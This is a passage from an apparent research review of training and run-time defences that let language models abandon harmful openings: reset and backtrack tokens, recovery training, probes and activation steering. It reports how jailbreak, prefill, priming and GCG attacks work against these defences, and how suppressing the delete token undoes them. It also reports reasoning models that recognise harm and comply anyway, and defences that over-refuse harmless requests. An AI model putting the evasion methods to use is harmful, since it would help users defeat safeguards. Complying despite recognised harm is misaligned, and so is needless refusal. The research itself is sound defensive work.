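Each training example has a request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. A safety classifier checks random openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. The model then learns to follow that opening with a reset and the safe answer. If x is the request, h the unsafe opening, r the reset token and y the safe answer, the loss is

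L = −E[log p(r, y | x, h)] − E[log p(y | x)]

The second term trains the model to give the safe answer directly. The unsafe words appear only as context, as in Qi and colleagues' recipe.

After this stage alone, a Llama model reset on only 0.2% of the requests in the safety tests. Zhang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization with two kinds of pairs. The first trains the model to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the full unsafe answer. The second trains it to prefer a complete safe answer over one that breaks off, resets and becomes unsafe.

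Both answers in a pair start with the same words, so the probability of those words cancels out. If u is the rest of the unsafe answer, the first kind of pair compares

log p(h, r, y | x) − log p(h, u | x) = log p(r, y | x, h) − log p(u | x, h)

The training therefore teaches the model to recover from a bad opening, which ordinary preference pairs don't do. The Llama model now reset on 49.9% of the requests.

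The design assumes at most one reset per answer, so the output is still a single sequence of tokens that standard training methods can handle. Unlimited backspaces would let the text shrink and grow, and training would have to treat writing as a series of decisions about a changing text, as Cundy and Ermon do. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers after a reset were almost always safe in their ordinary tests, so a second reset seemed unnecessary.

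The table compares models trained on the same data with and without resets.

| Measure | Gemma-2-2B, no reset | Gemma-2-2B, with reset | Llama-3-8B, no reset | Llama-3-8B, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 1,033 test requests | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Requests with an unsafe answer in ten tries | over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
| Success rate of a compliant prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
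| Helpfulness on MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.20 | 4.96 | 6.68 | 7.12 |

The prefill result is the most relevant here. The Llama model reset in 98.9% of prefilled answers, so it could abandon an opening that the other version nearly always continued. Helpfulness changed little and in opposite directions. These 2024 results come from small models that the researchers trained from base versions with about 1,400 safety pairs, so they don't show how much a reset token would help a current commercial model.

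### Removing only the bad passage

A full reset is wasteful when the request is harmless and the only problem is one offensive sentence in a long answer. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a method that lets the model return to any point in its answer. The model writes a backtrack token, copies the offending passage, writes a replace token and a safe version of the passage, and then continues. Each safety policy can have its own tokens, so a provider can, for example, make corrections for racism more likely or switch off medical corrections for a researcher studying what the model knows.

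The training data consisted of 128,000 questions and answers by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The answers started normally, then included harmful passages, each with a safe replacement. In a test with 100 prefills that began helpfully and turned toxic, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model failed in 52% of cases and the BSAFE version in 9%. On a separate set of 300 harmful requests, the failure rate fell from 61.0% to 5.7%.

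Sel and colleagues also report that a "reset" baseline failed 45% of the time on the first test. This is weak evidence that BSAFE is better than the reset token, because they describe the baseline as Qi and colleagues' method, which trains a model to refuse without deleting any text.

The backtrack tokens can also help preserve safety during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples, but held it close to its original behaviour wherever the original model gave the backtrack tokens a combined probability above 1%. Prefills then succeeded for 7.7% of the 300 requests, compared with 80.3% when they protected only the first few tokens of each answer. The method works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning cooperates, so it would suit a company that fine-tunes models for customers.

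Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, shortened the correction to two tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for the number of tokens to remove, so the model no longer has to copy the bad passage. They also found that BSAFE's training data had made answers worse. A model trained on it won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary chat model, a drop in quality that the mathematics tests in the BSAFE paper had not shown. They made new data by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the model they were training, so the original answer supplied the correct continuation. With this data, the win rate rose to 49.4%.

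Suppose a model is writing a 1,000-token answer that is harmless except for tokens 781 to 800, which are offensive. It detects the problem at token 800 and writes a replacement of the same length. The table shows how many tokens it generates beyond the 1,000 in the final answer.

| Method | Wasted output | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 800 discarded tokens and the reset token | 801 |
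| BSAFE | 20 offensive tokens, a copy of them and two special tokens | 42 |
| Backspace | 20 offensive tokens and 20 backspaces | 40 |
| Backtrack by 20 | 20 offensive tokens and two special tokens | 22 |

At 25 tokens per second, the full reset adds 32 seconds and the shortest correction adds less than one. But if the request itself is harmful, the first 780 tokens may be harmful too, and removing only the last 20 would leave most of the harm in place. In that case, a full reset followed by a short refusal is safer and takes little time.

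### Rewarding a good correction

The new method also has a reinforcement learning stage, in which a separate critic model grades the answers of the model being trained. An answer scores 1 if it has no violation and −1 if it has an uncorrected one. Deleting harmless text scores −0.5. Deleting a violation scores 1 if the resulting answer is safe and useful, and −0.2 if it isn't.

These values determine how cautious the model should be. Suppose a passage has probability q of being a violation, the rest of the answer is safe, and every correction succeeds. The average reward is 1 − 2q for continuing and 1.5q − 0.5 for backtracking, so backtracking is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. A larger penalty for needless deletion would raise this threshold, causing fewer false alarms but more missed violations. A corrected violation also earns the same reward as an answer that never contained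 one, which makes sense only if nobody sees the deleted text.

Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the range of attack success rates.

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
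| Backtracking examples only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Backtracking examples and reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Training on examples alone was enough to handle inserted text, which resembles the training data. It helped much less when the model wrote the harmful text itself, where reinforcement learning on the model's own mistakes produced most of the improvement. This supports the earlier concern that a model can resist other people's harmful openings and still follow its own.

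The final models scored about the same as the originals on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. When the critic's accuracy fell from about 98% to 82%, harmful requests still succeeded only 2–4% of the time.

### Text the reader has already seen

Most chat services stream their answers, so a reader may see a passage before the model deletes it, as with the highlight in the dialogue system. Withholding the answer until it is complete would avoid this but rule out streaming.

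Sel and colleagues propose holding back a small buffer of recent tokens, which hides a violation only if the model detects it before the words leave the buffer. In the worked example, a 40-token buffer would hide the offensive passage, but a full reset would still delete 760 harmless tokens that the reader had already seen.

Longer buffers give more protection but make users wait. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CARE*, using a separate safety model that detected harmful text and triggered a rewrite. As they enlarged the buffer, the share of harmful responses fell to about 1%, but the average wait rose to about 120 tokens. The quality of the answers also declined gradually.

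Streaming is less of a problem when only the finished product matters. In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix security flaws in code as they write it. An ordinary model is stuck with such a flaw once it has written it, a problem they call the "commitment trap". Their software shows new code immediately, hides each correction while the model writes it, and then swaps it in.

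Training Qwen2.5-7B to revise its code raised the share of C programs that passed the security checks from 64.4% to 73.8%, with about 7% more output. Training on the corrected code without the revision steps gave only 66.5%, so most of the gain came from practising revision. A flaw in code does the programmer no harm if the model quickly fixes it, but a reader who has seen dangerous instructions can still use them after the model deletes them.

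### Ignoring or suppressing the token

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the discarded text or block the delete token. When Sel and colleagues blocked their backtracking tokens, the success rate for harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the ordinary chat model's 24%. Blocking them only in the middle of answers raised the rate to 7%. Most of the safety gain therefore depends on the user not controlling the software that runs the model.

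Zhang and colleagues reply that their method is for hosted services. They assume an attacker may know the model's parameters but can't put the reset token in a request or change its probability. This is a reasonable assumption for a company's own service.

Under these conditions, a version of GCG also optimized to keep the chance of a reset below 0.7% at every token succeeded 21.0% of the time against the Llama model with resets, compared with 73.0% against the one without them. The attack has to suppress the reset at every position because a single successful reset is enough to stop it.

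An attack called AutoDAN, which wraps the request in a long text resembling a handwritten jailbreak, succeeded more often, at 37.0%. The model reset in 84.5% of these answers. Even if the other 15.5% were all unsafe, at least 21.5% of the answers were unsafe despite a reset. A single reset is not always enough because the text that misled the model is still in the request. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider could show a standard refusal whenever the model resets. That would have limited AutoDAN's success rate to at most 15.5%, but users would also see a refusal whenever the model reset a safe answer by mistake.

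### Missed problems and false alarms

A delete token can't help if the model doesn't detect anything wrong. In one published example, the Llama model wrote a threatening message to an actor and never reset.

In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) directly measured error detection in small models that can move a cursor and delete text. Diab inserted a mistake as if the model had just written it, then recorded the probability that the model would delete it next. The probability was 85–87% for a word that repeated the one before it, but 5% for a plausible but wrong word, about the same as the 4% for a correct word. The mistakes in training were words copied from nearby text, so the models had mainly learned to catch that kind of error.

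These models have at most 300 million parameters and no safety training, so the percentages don't carry over to chat models, but the pattern could. A model trained on blatant violations might miss a dangerous detail in a dry technical passage. Zhang and colleagues argue that unsafe text is often easier to recognise than a factual or reasoning error. Kwon's probes partly support this, since models often detect harm even when they comply.

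False alarms are common too. The Llama model reset on about half of the safety tests, although the version without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of them. In one example it refused, reset and refused again. The preference pairs may explain this. They penalise a needless reset only when the answer after it is unsafe, so the model never learns to avoid replacing one safe answer with another.

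On these tests, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety. The model almost never reset on ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues found that making corrections more likely increased one model's token use by 54% but raised its security score by only 1.4 percentage points. Even at the normal setting, a third of the 40 revised programs they inspected had changes unrelated to security.

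The reinforcement learning method addresses false alarms directly by penalizing needless deletion. But Sel and colleagues checked usefulness mainly with academic tests and everyday questions. The test suggested earlier for recovery training, which uses harmless answers containing an alarming passage, would also show how often these models delete text they should have kept.

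## Reasoning models and diffusion models as tests of the explanation

Reasoning models write a draft before they answer, and diffusion models can fill in the words of an answer in any order. If models continue harmful answers because they commit too early to the first words, both should continue them less often than standard models do.

Reasoning models and diffusion models are natural experiments. Nobody built them to test this explanation, so other differences from ordinary chat models could explain the results. Many open reasoning models have had little safety training, and they write far more text than ordinary chat models. The open diffusion models that researchers test most often have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, read text in both directions, and have had different safety training from the chat models used for comparison.

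### A private draft

If a chat service hides a reasoning model's draft, the model can change course before the user sees anything, much as a speaker does in a covert repair. But the model still writes the draft one token at a time, and the whole draft stays in the context when the answer begins. Struppek and colleagues saw refusals after harmful reasoning, but these are a safeguard only if the service hides the draft.

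The cleanest comparison uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters this way, using four attacks that change only the user's request. On AdvBench, switching reasoning on raised the attack success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and attack. For the largest model, GCG's success rate rose from 0.8% to 9.2% and AutoDAN's from 22.9% to 40.2%.

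The scoring may explain some of this increase. Yang found that keyword matching worked badly because the models discussed law and ethics in their reasoning, so the scored text evidently included the draft. A harmful draft followed by a refusal could therefore count as a success. In other cases the models called a request illegal or unethical and then answered it for "educational purposes", another example of recognising harm without refusing.

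Yang also compared reasoning models with separate chat models of similar size and found much larger gaps. GCG succeeded 0.2% of the time against a Llama 3 chat model and 39.0% against a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built from a Llama model. These two models differ in training as well as in whether they draft, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of drafting.

### Refusal at the end of the reasoning

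In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which a reasoning model turns from refusing to complying. They trained a probe to tell refusals of AdvBench requests from ordinary answers, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the probe's estimated chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning. Safer models showed little or no drop.

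The probe may detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because all the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and the other answers came from ordinary conversations. A high score during the reasoning would then mean only that the model was still processing something harmful. The drop does not appear with harmless requests, but their scores have little room to fall.

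The interventions are stronger evidence. Yin and colleagues switched off the roughly 3% of attention heads that most lowered the score at the end of the reasoning, and attack success fell below 10%. They warn that such edits can damage other abilities. Forcing the model to stop reasoning early also made it refuse more often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a longer draft gives a model more chance to reconsider.

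They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, cut attack success from 32.0% to 5.0% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Training on all the examples cut it to 2.5%. A comparison with training on 700 randomly chosen examples would show how much the selection contributed.

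Studies of mathematics problems also suggest that more reasoning isn't always better. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three reasoning models correct solutions, but the models often ignored them and reasoned their way to wrong answers. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that outside interference reduced the performance of two Qwen3 models by a larger share when they reasoned for longer. Despite the title, that experiment used competition mathematics and did not measure refusals.

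### Borrowed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested how far the opening of a draft commits a model. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning and made other models continue from there. These openings came from the least safe and the safest of five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large reasoning model. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received a safe final answer.

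| Model | No borrowed opening | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The two donors' scores barely changed when they continued from their own reasoning, so the content of the opening matters much more than the act of inserting it. Peng and colleagues report that the safer opening raised the other DeepSeek models' scores by 91.7% on average, but most of that increase comes from the smallest model, whose score more than tripled. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than two percentage points. Qwen3 became less safe with either opening, probably because both donors were less safe than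 Qwen3.

A private draft therefore has the same weakness as a public answer, though the largest DeepSeek model still gave safe answers to about a third of the requests after the worst opening.

### Learning to override a bad start

Peng and colleagues then trained models to recover, using reinforcement learning. They gave about half of the safety-related training requests a flawed opening of around 500 words. For harmful requests, this reasoning leaned towards complying, and for harmless ones it leaned towards refusing. The model finished the reasoning and wrote an answer several times for each request, and a reward R scored each final answer. The training signal for attempt i is

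Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same request. Suppose one attempt in four recovers and gets a reward of 1, while the others follow the bad opening and get 0. The successful attempt then has a signal of about 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training makes the recovery more likely. If no attempt recovers, the rewards are all equal and that request contributes nothing to training. As in Qi and colleagues' recipe, the borrowed text is only context.

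The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. WildJailbreak is a set of harmful requests in disguise.

| Test | Original | Same training, no flawed openings | With flawed openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers on WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
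| Helpfulness on harmless XSTest requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

The last row is encouraging because earlier forms of recovery training often made models refuse harmless requests. Training the model to recover from excessive caution as well as from harm may have prevented this. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 96.8% on XSTest with or without the flawed openings, so the benefit may be limited to models that would otherwise become too cautious.

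The flawed openings worked best when only some harmful requests had them. When every harmful request had one, the model did not learn to begin safely by itself. Training with safe openings was less effective than training with no openings, because the model could earn the reward by continuing the safe openings.

In a harder test, the researchers replaced the whole draft with harmful reasoning and let the model write only the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after the same training without flawed openings. The model had no chance to reconsider in the draft, so its training must have made the answer depend less on the draft.

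### The self-correction blind spot

Reasoning models also correct ordinary mistakes that other models leave standing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models without reasoning the same mistake in two places. In one condition the mistake was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The mistakes ranged from sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 to faulty steps in long solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

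blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's answer) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the mistake, but in 20% when the mistake is its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could often correct the same mistake in the user's message.

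Adding "Wait", a word that signals a correction, after the mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training. With reasoning switched off, adding the word raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy after its own mistakes from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it achieved with reasoning switched on.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to a lack of self-correction examples in training data. The median example in several common instruction datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the median example contains 30 in one large set of reasoning text and 170 in another. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them mathematical, reduced its blind spot on the mathematical tests by 76.0%.

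Adding "Wait" also seems to work differently from presenting the mistake as the user's. Tsui found a pattern in the activations that separates mistakes presented as the model's from those presented as the user's, and shifting it towards the user's side made two models correct themselves more often. Adding "Wait" produced a similar improvement but barely changed this pattern.

The 64.5% figure comes from inserted mistakes, which are a kind of prefill, so it does not measure how often models miss errors they make naturally. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

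All of this evidence concerns mistakes. Tsui states that the inserted errors were mathematical and logical, with no harmful content, so the experiments do not show that "Wait" would stop a harmful answer. The effect may not fully carry over, because a wrong sum conflicts with a correct answer that the model can work out, whereas harmful instructions may be exactly what the user asked for. After "Wait", a model could add a forgotten step as naturally as it could refuse. Peng and colleagues provide closer evidence, since their models learned to abandon harmful reasoning, but they tested training rather than an inserted word.

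### Filling in the blanks

A masked diffusion model starts with the request and a row of blanks, called masks, where the answer will go. On each pass it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and turns the rest back into blanks. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The probability it gives to a token at position i is

p(yᵢ | x, y_S)

where x is the request and y_S is the set of tokens filled in so far, which can lie on either side of position i.

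In the usual procedure for diffusion language models, however, a filled token never changes, as Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) explain in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*. The model's prediction for a position can change from one pass to the next only while that position is blank. These models therefore test the effect of writing from left to right, but they still commit to every token. Engineers could let the program blank out a filled token again, and *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses masking as part of a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

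### A few harmful tokens in any position

Yamabe and Sakuma took harmful answers from a model without safety training and inserted a few tokens from them at random positions in a diffusion model's 128-token answer while the model was filling it in. LLaDA Instruct, a diffusion model with safety training, gave harmful answers to 2.0% of JailbreakBench requests without any insertion. The rate rose to 17.3% with one inserted token, 44.0% with about four and 88.7% with about sixteen. Yamabe and Sakuma call this the priming vulnerability, and in slides from 2026 they compare it to the weakness that prefills exploit in ordinary chat models.

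They attribute it to training that always starts from a blank answer, so the model never practises recovering from harmful text. To test this, they trained two versions of LLaDA with the same method and reward. One always started from a blank answer, and the other started from answers that already contained harmful tokens, the number of which increased during training. With about sixteen harmful tokens in place, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time against the first version and 8.3% against the second. This is some of the clearest evidence for the missing-examples explanation, because only the starting point differed.

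With about 32 harmful tokens, a quarter of the answer, the second version still failed to recover half the time. Its average score on 11 tests of general ability hardly changed, but none of those tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### When a token is fixed and where it stands

In an ordinary chat model, the first words of the answer are also the first that the model commits to. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used diffusion models to separate a word's position from when the model commits to it. The researchers always fixed a short compliant phrase in a blank answer of 128 tokens before the first pass, and varied only its position. The table shows the attack success rate on 313 harmful requests for two models with safety training.

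| Position of the compliant phrase | LLaDA Instruct | Dream Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| An eighth of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7% | 5.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments affect safety wherever they appear. That holds for LLaDA, but for Dream the effect nearly disappears in the second half of the answer. Some of the decline may also occur because the phrase introduces a list of steps and a late position leaves little room for one. In one published example, the answer opened with a refusal and became harmful only after the inserted phrase, much like the answers in Lyu and colleagues' insertion attack.

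A refusal phrase had the opposite effect on the base versions of both models. It cut the base LLaDA model's rate of harmful answers from 86.3% to 7.7% when placed at the start of the answer, and to 41.9% when placed three quarters of the way in. The base model evidently associates refusal words with safe text both before and after them.

Wang and colleagues also tested timing by fixing a single refusal word on different passes. Fixing it on the earliest passes reduced harm most, and fixing it after about the eighth had little effect. However, they fixed the word only if the model already ranked it first for some blank position. If that happened less often on later passes, they intervened in fewer answers, which would also weaken the measured effect. *DiffuGuard* also reports that the safety of the tokens fixed early largely determines whether the final answer is safe.

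In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, signs of a refusal appeared in the model's predictions at some point, but it kept refusal words in only 4.1% of them. The signs were also weaker and briefer than in safe answers. Like ordinary chat models, LLaDA had some internal tendency to refuse, but this did not determine what it wrote.

### Whether diffusion models are safer

Some comparisons do favour diffusion models. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GCG on LLaDA 1.5, making it write strictly from left to right, as ordinary chat models do. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% for a Llama 3 model in an earlier study. LLaDA's early predictions often contained compliant words, which it then replaced with a refusal.

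If diffusion protects this model, the order of writing can't be the reason, since the researchers had fixed that order. But the attack may have been badly suited to the model. GCG has to calculate how changes to the request affect the probability of a harmful answer, which is difficult when the model can produce that answer through many sequences of steps. Yamabe and Sakuma adapted the attack to target only the first pass, and it succeeded 49.5% of the time against the same LLaDA model, about the same as the figure for Llama 3.

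He and colleagues suggest that each pass moves the answer closer to safety. If D is the probability that the current answer is unsafe, they assume that after each pass

D(next) ≤ α × D(current)

with α below 1. If α were always 0.95, the 32 passes they used would cut the probability to 19% of its starting value. This is an assumption that they check with keyword matching, and not something they derive from how diffusion works. Yamabe and Sakuma's results count against it as a general rule. When they inserted one harmful token on the first of 128 passes, LLaDA 1.5 had 127 passes left to correct its course, yet harmful answers rose from 1.0% to 14.7%.

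The assumption also fails when a harmful request is embedded in a structured task. He and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 86% of the time against LLaDA and 87% against LLaDA 1.5, and the probability of an unsafe answer hardly fell from pass to pass. It succeeded only 33% of the time against Dream. In a small trial on Google's Gemini Diffusion, it produced unsafe answers to five of ten requests. Repeated passes may therefore just reinforce the direction an answer has already taken, as autoregressive consistency does in ordinary chat models.

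### Left-to-right writing or conditioning on harmful text

The diffusion results show that the failure doesn't require writing from left to right. Scattered harmful tokens redirected models that fill in their answers in random order, so the more general cause is that a model conditions its predictions on whatever text is already there.

Position still matters, because a compliant phrase did the most damage at the start of the text even when its timing stayed the same. This is probably because the opening of a text usually indicates what will follow, and models learn this from their training data whatever order they write in. Ordinary chat models commit to the opening before they have written anything that could counteract it, so writing left to right probably worsens the problem rather than causing it.

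Neither design tests whether the text's permanence matters, because the diffusion models keep every filled token and the reasoning models keep the whole draft in context. A direct test would insert the same harmful tokens into one diffusion model under two decoding rules, one that keeps filled tokens and one that lets the model blank them out again. If permanence contributes much to the problem, the second rule should produce far fewer harmful answers. If the model seldom removes the tokens even when it can, the influence of the existing text is the larger obstacle.

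## Defences at run time and evidence from deployed systems

A company that runs a model can also intervene while the model is writing, without retraining it. Its software can check the answer every few words, adjust the model's activations or cut the answer off, and its interface can reject prefills. These defences require control of the software, so they can protect a hosted chat service but not a model that an attacker runs on their own computer.

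### Asking again partway through

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse straight after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) use this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by inserting the marker again in the middle of an answer. The model then behaves as if it were starting a new reply, with the harmful text it has just written as part of the conversation, and often refuses.

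They built two versions. The rethinking version, which needs no training, pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the answer so far. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The probe version also adds the marker to a copy, but the model writes nothing. A linear probe reads the activations at the marker and stops the answer if they indicate harm. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens. It classified more than 99.5% of new readings correctly. Probes that read the latest word of the answer did consistently worse.

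Readings taken before the answer began were also much less useful, although a prefill can't alter them. At that point, the probe gave similar readings for harmful and harmless conversations, and the two became easier to tell apart as the answer grew. Many of the harmful requests were disguised, so the model may have had little evidence of harm until the answer spelled it out.

To test the method on long prefills, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The table shows the results of starting Gemma-2-9B's answers with 500 tokens of this text. The first column of figures gives the range over four sets of harmful requests.

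| Defence | Harmful answers refused or stopped | Harmless XSTest requests flagged by a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | no check |
| Recovery training, as in Qi and colleagues' recipe | 47.0–61.3% | no check |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

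The probe stayed close to 100% with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Rethinking depends more on how well the developer has trained the model to refuse. A 100-token prefill was enough to push Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate below 25%, but rethinking raised it to over 95% even with a 500-token prefill. Rethinking did much less for a reasoning model from DeepSeek, though the probe still stopped nearly every harmful answer from that model. The DeepSeek model therefore had the information it needed to refuse, even when it did not refuse.

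The probe also held up better under fine-tuning than recovery training did. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% of these cases after 1,000 steps. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

On average, attacks that change only the request succeeded against Gemma-2-9B more than half the time without the probe and 2% of the time with it. The software checked the reply every 25 tokens, and one flag at any point counted as a successful defence. A reply that the probe stopped after 400 harmful tokens scored the same as one it stopped after 25, so the 2% doesn't measure how much harmful text a user would have seen.

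A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, which is as long as generating one token. Checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to generation time. Rethinking can add 20 tokens per check, which means 20% more tokens when checking every 100 tokens and 80% more when checking every 25. A separate safety model has to process the whole text at each check, which took nearly half a second for a 10,000-token answer. The probe needs access to the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it.

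### Restoring the signal from before the prefill

J-Anchor changes the model's activations so that it keeps its initial tendency to refuse. Yang and colleagues designed it to counter the fading of the refusal signal that they had observed during prefills. The software measures the refusal and harm signals at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the prefill begins. It expresses each as

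z = (c − μ) / σ

where c is the strength of the signal, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over 500 harmless requests. A score of 0 is typical of a harmless request. If the larger of the two scores, averaged over three layers, is 0.75 or lower, the software leaves the answer alone. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × max(z_refusal, z_harm)

The constant ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. For example, if the refusal score is 1.0, the harm score is 1.5 and ρ is 3, the target is 4.5. At every token of the prefill, the software adds just enough of the refusal pattern to bring the score up to 4.5. Once the model is writing its own text, the software steps in only if the score drops below its original value of 1.0. (The refusal signal has several components, and the software handles each one separately.)

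Using the larger score means that recognising harm can push a model to refuse, even if its own tendency to refuse was weak.

The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for three small models, on which they also tested Any-Depth Alignment. They measured attack success using a short prefill on StrongREJECT's harmful requests. The other columns show the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model ended up refusing.

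| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: J-Anchor | Refused: no defence | Refused: J-Anchor | Refused: rethinking | Refused: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 48.0% | 40.8% |

Attacks with 500-token prefills succeeded at most 2.5% of the time against J-Anchor on these three models. A fourth model, Qwen3 8B, still gave harmful answers to 11.5% of the StrongREJECT requests, down from 90.7%.

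Any-Depth Alignment has a far higher false-alarm rate here than in the original paper. Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues counted only flags from their own checks, not refusals by the model itself. But subtracting those refusals still leaves an increase of about 48 percentage points for the probe on Gemma 4 and 35 on Qwen3.5. On Llama the increase is under one point, which agrees with the original result. The method may work badly on some newer models, or the second team may have set up a rival's method less carefully than its own. A developer would have to measure false alarms on its own model before relying on either paper.

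J-Anchor's results on Gemma 4 are also hard to interpret, because attack success on that model still fell to 0.3% when the researchers replaced the refusal pattern with random patterns. Almost any disturbance seems to stop its harmful text, so the result isn't evidence that restoring refusal in particular helped. The other three models provide that evidence, since random patterns left their attack success between 34.5% and 49.5%.

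J-Anchor also relies on the model detecting a problem before it starts to answer. *HARC* reports that CodeAttack suppresses both signals at that point, so J-Anchor would probably not intervene in such an answer, but a check partway through could still catch it. The two methods could therefore work together. J-Anchor is more intrusive because, once active, it can change activations at every token in nearly half of the model's layers. It doesn't alter the model's weights, but only someone who runs the model can use it.

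### Halting on word scores

A simpler rule looks only at the scores the model gives to possible next words. In Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the software keeps one list of words that suggest compliance, such as "sure", and another of words that suggest refusal, such as "sorry". At each token it computes

margin = average score of compliance words − average score of refusal words

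using the ten highest-scoring tokens from each list. If the margin hasn't dropped below zero within the first five tokens, the software stops the answer and shows a standard refusal.

Park and colleagues tested the rule on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three attacks and 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. The overall attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended on the attack. Averaged over the four models, the success rate fell from 57.9% to 3.3% for an attack that puts the request into a fixed template, and from 43.8% to 18.8% for GCG. The rate stayed at 17.1% for an attack spread over several turns of conversation.

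The rule caused no false alarms on plain harmless questions, which is surprising because it stops answers that show no early sign of refusal, and most helpful answers should show none. The margin probably drops below zero often in ordinary text, because the lists include pieces of phrases, such as digits, that turn up everywhere. The multi-turn results support this explanation. The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, so the margin must have dropped below zero within five tokens in every one, even though the model complied.

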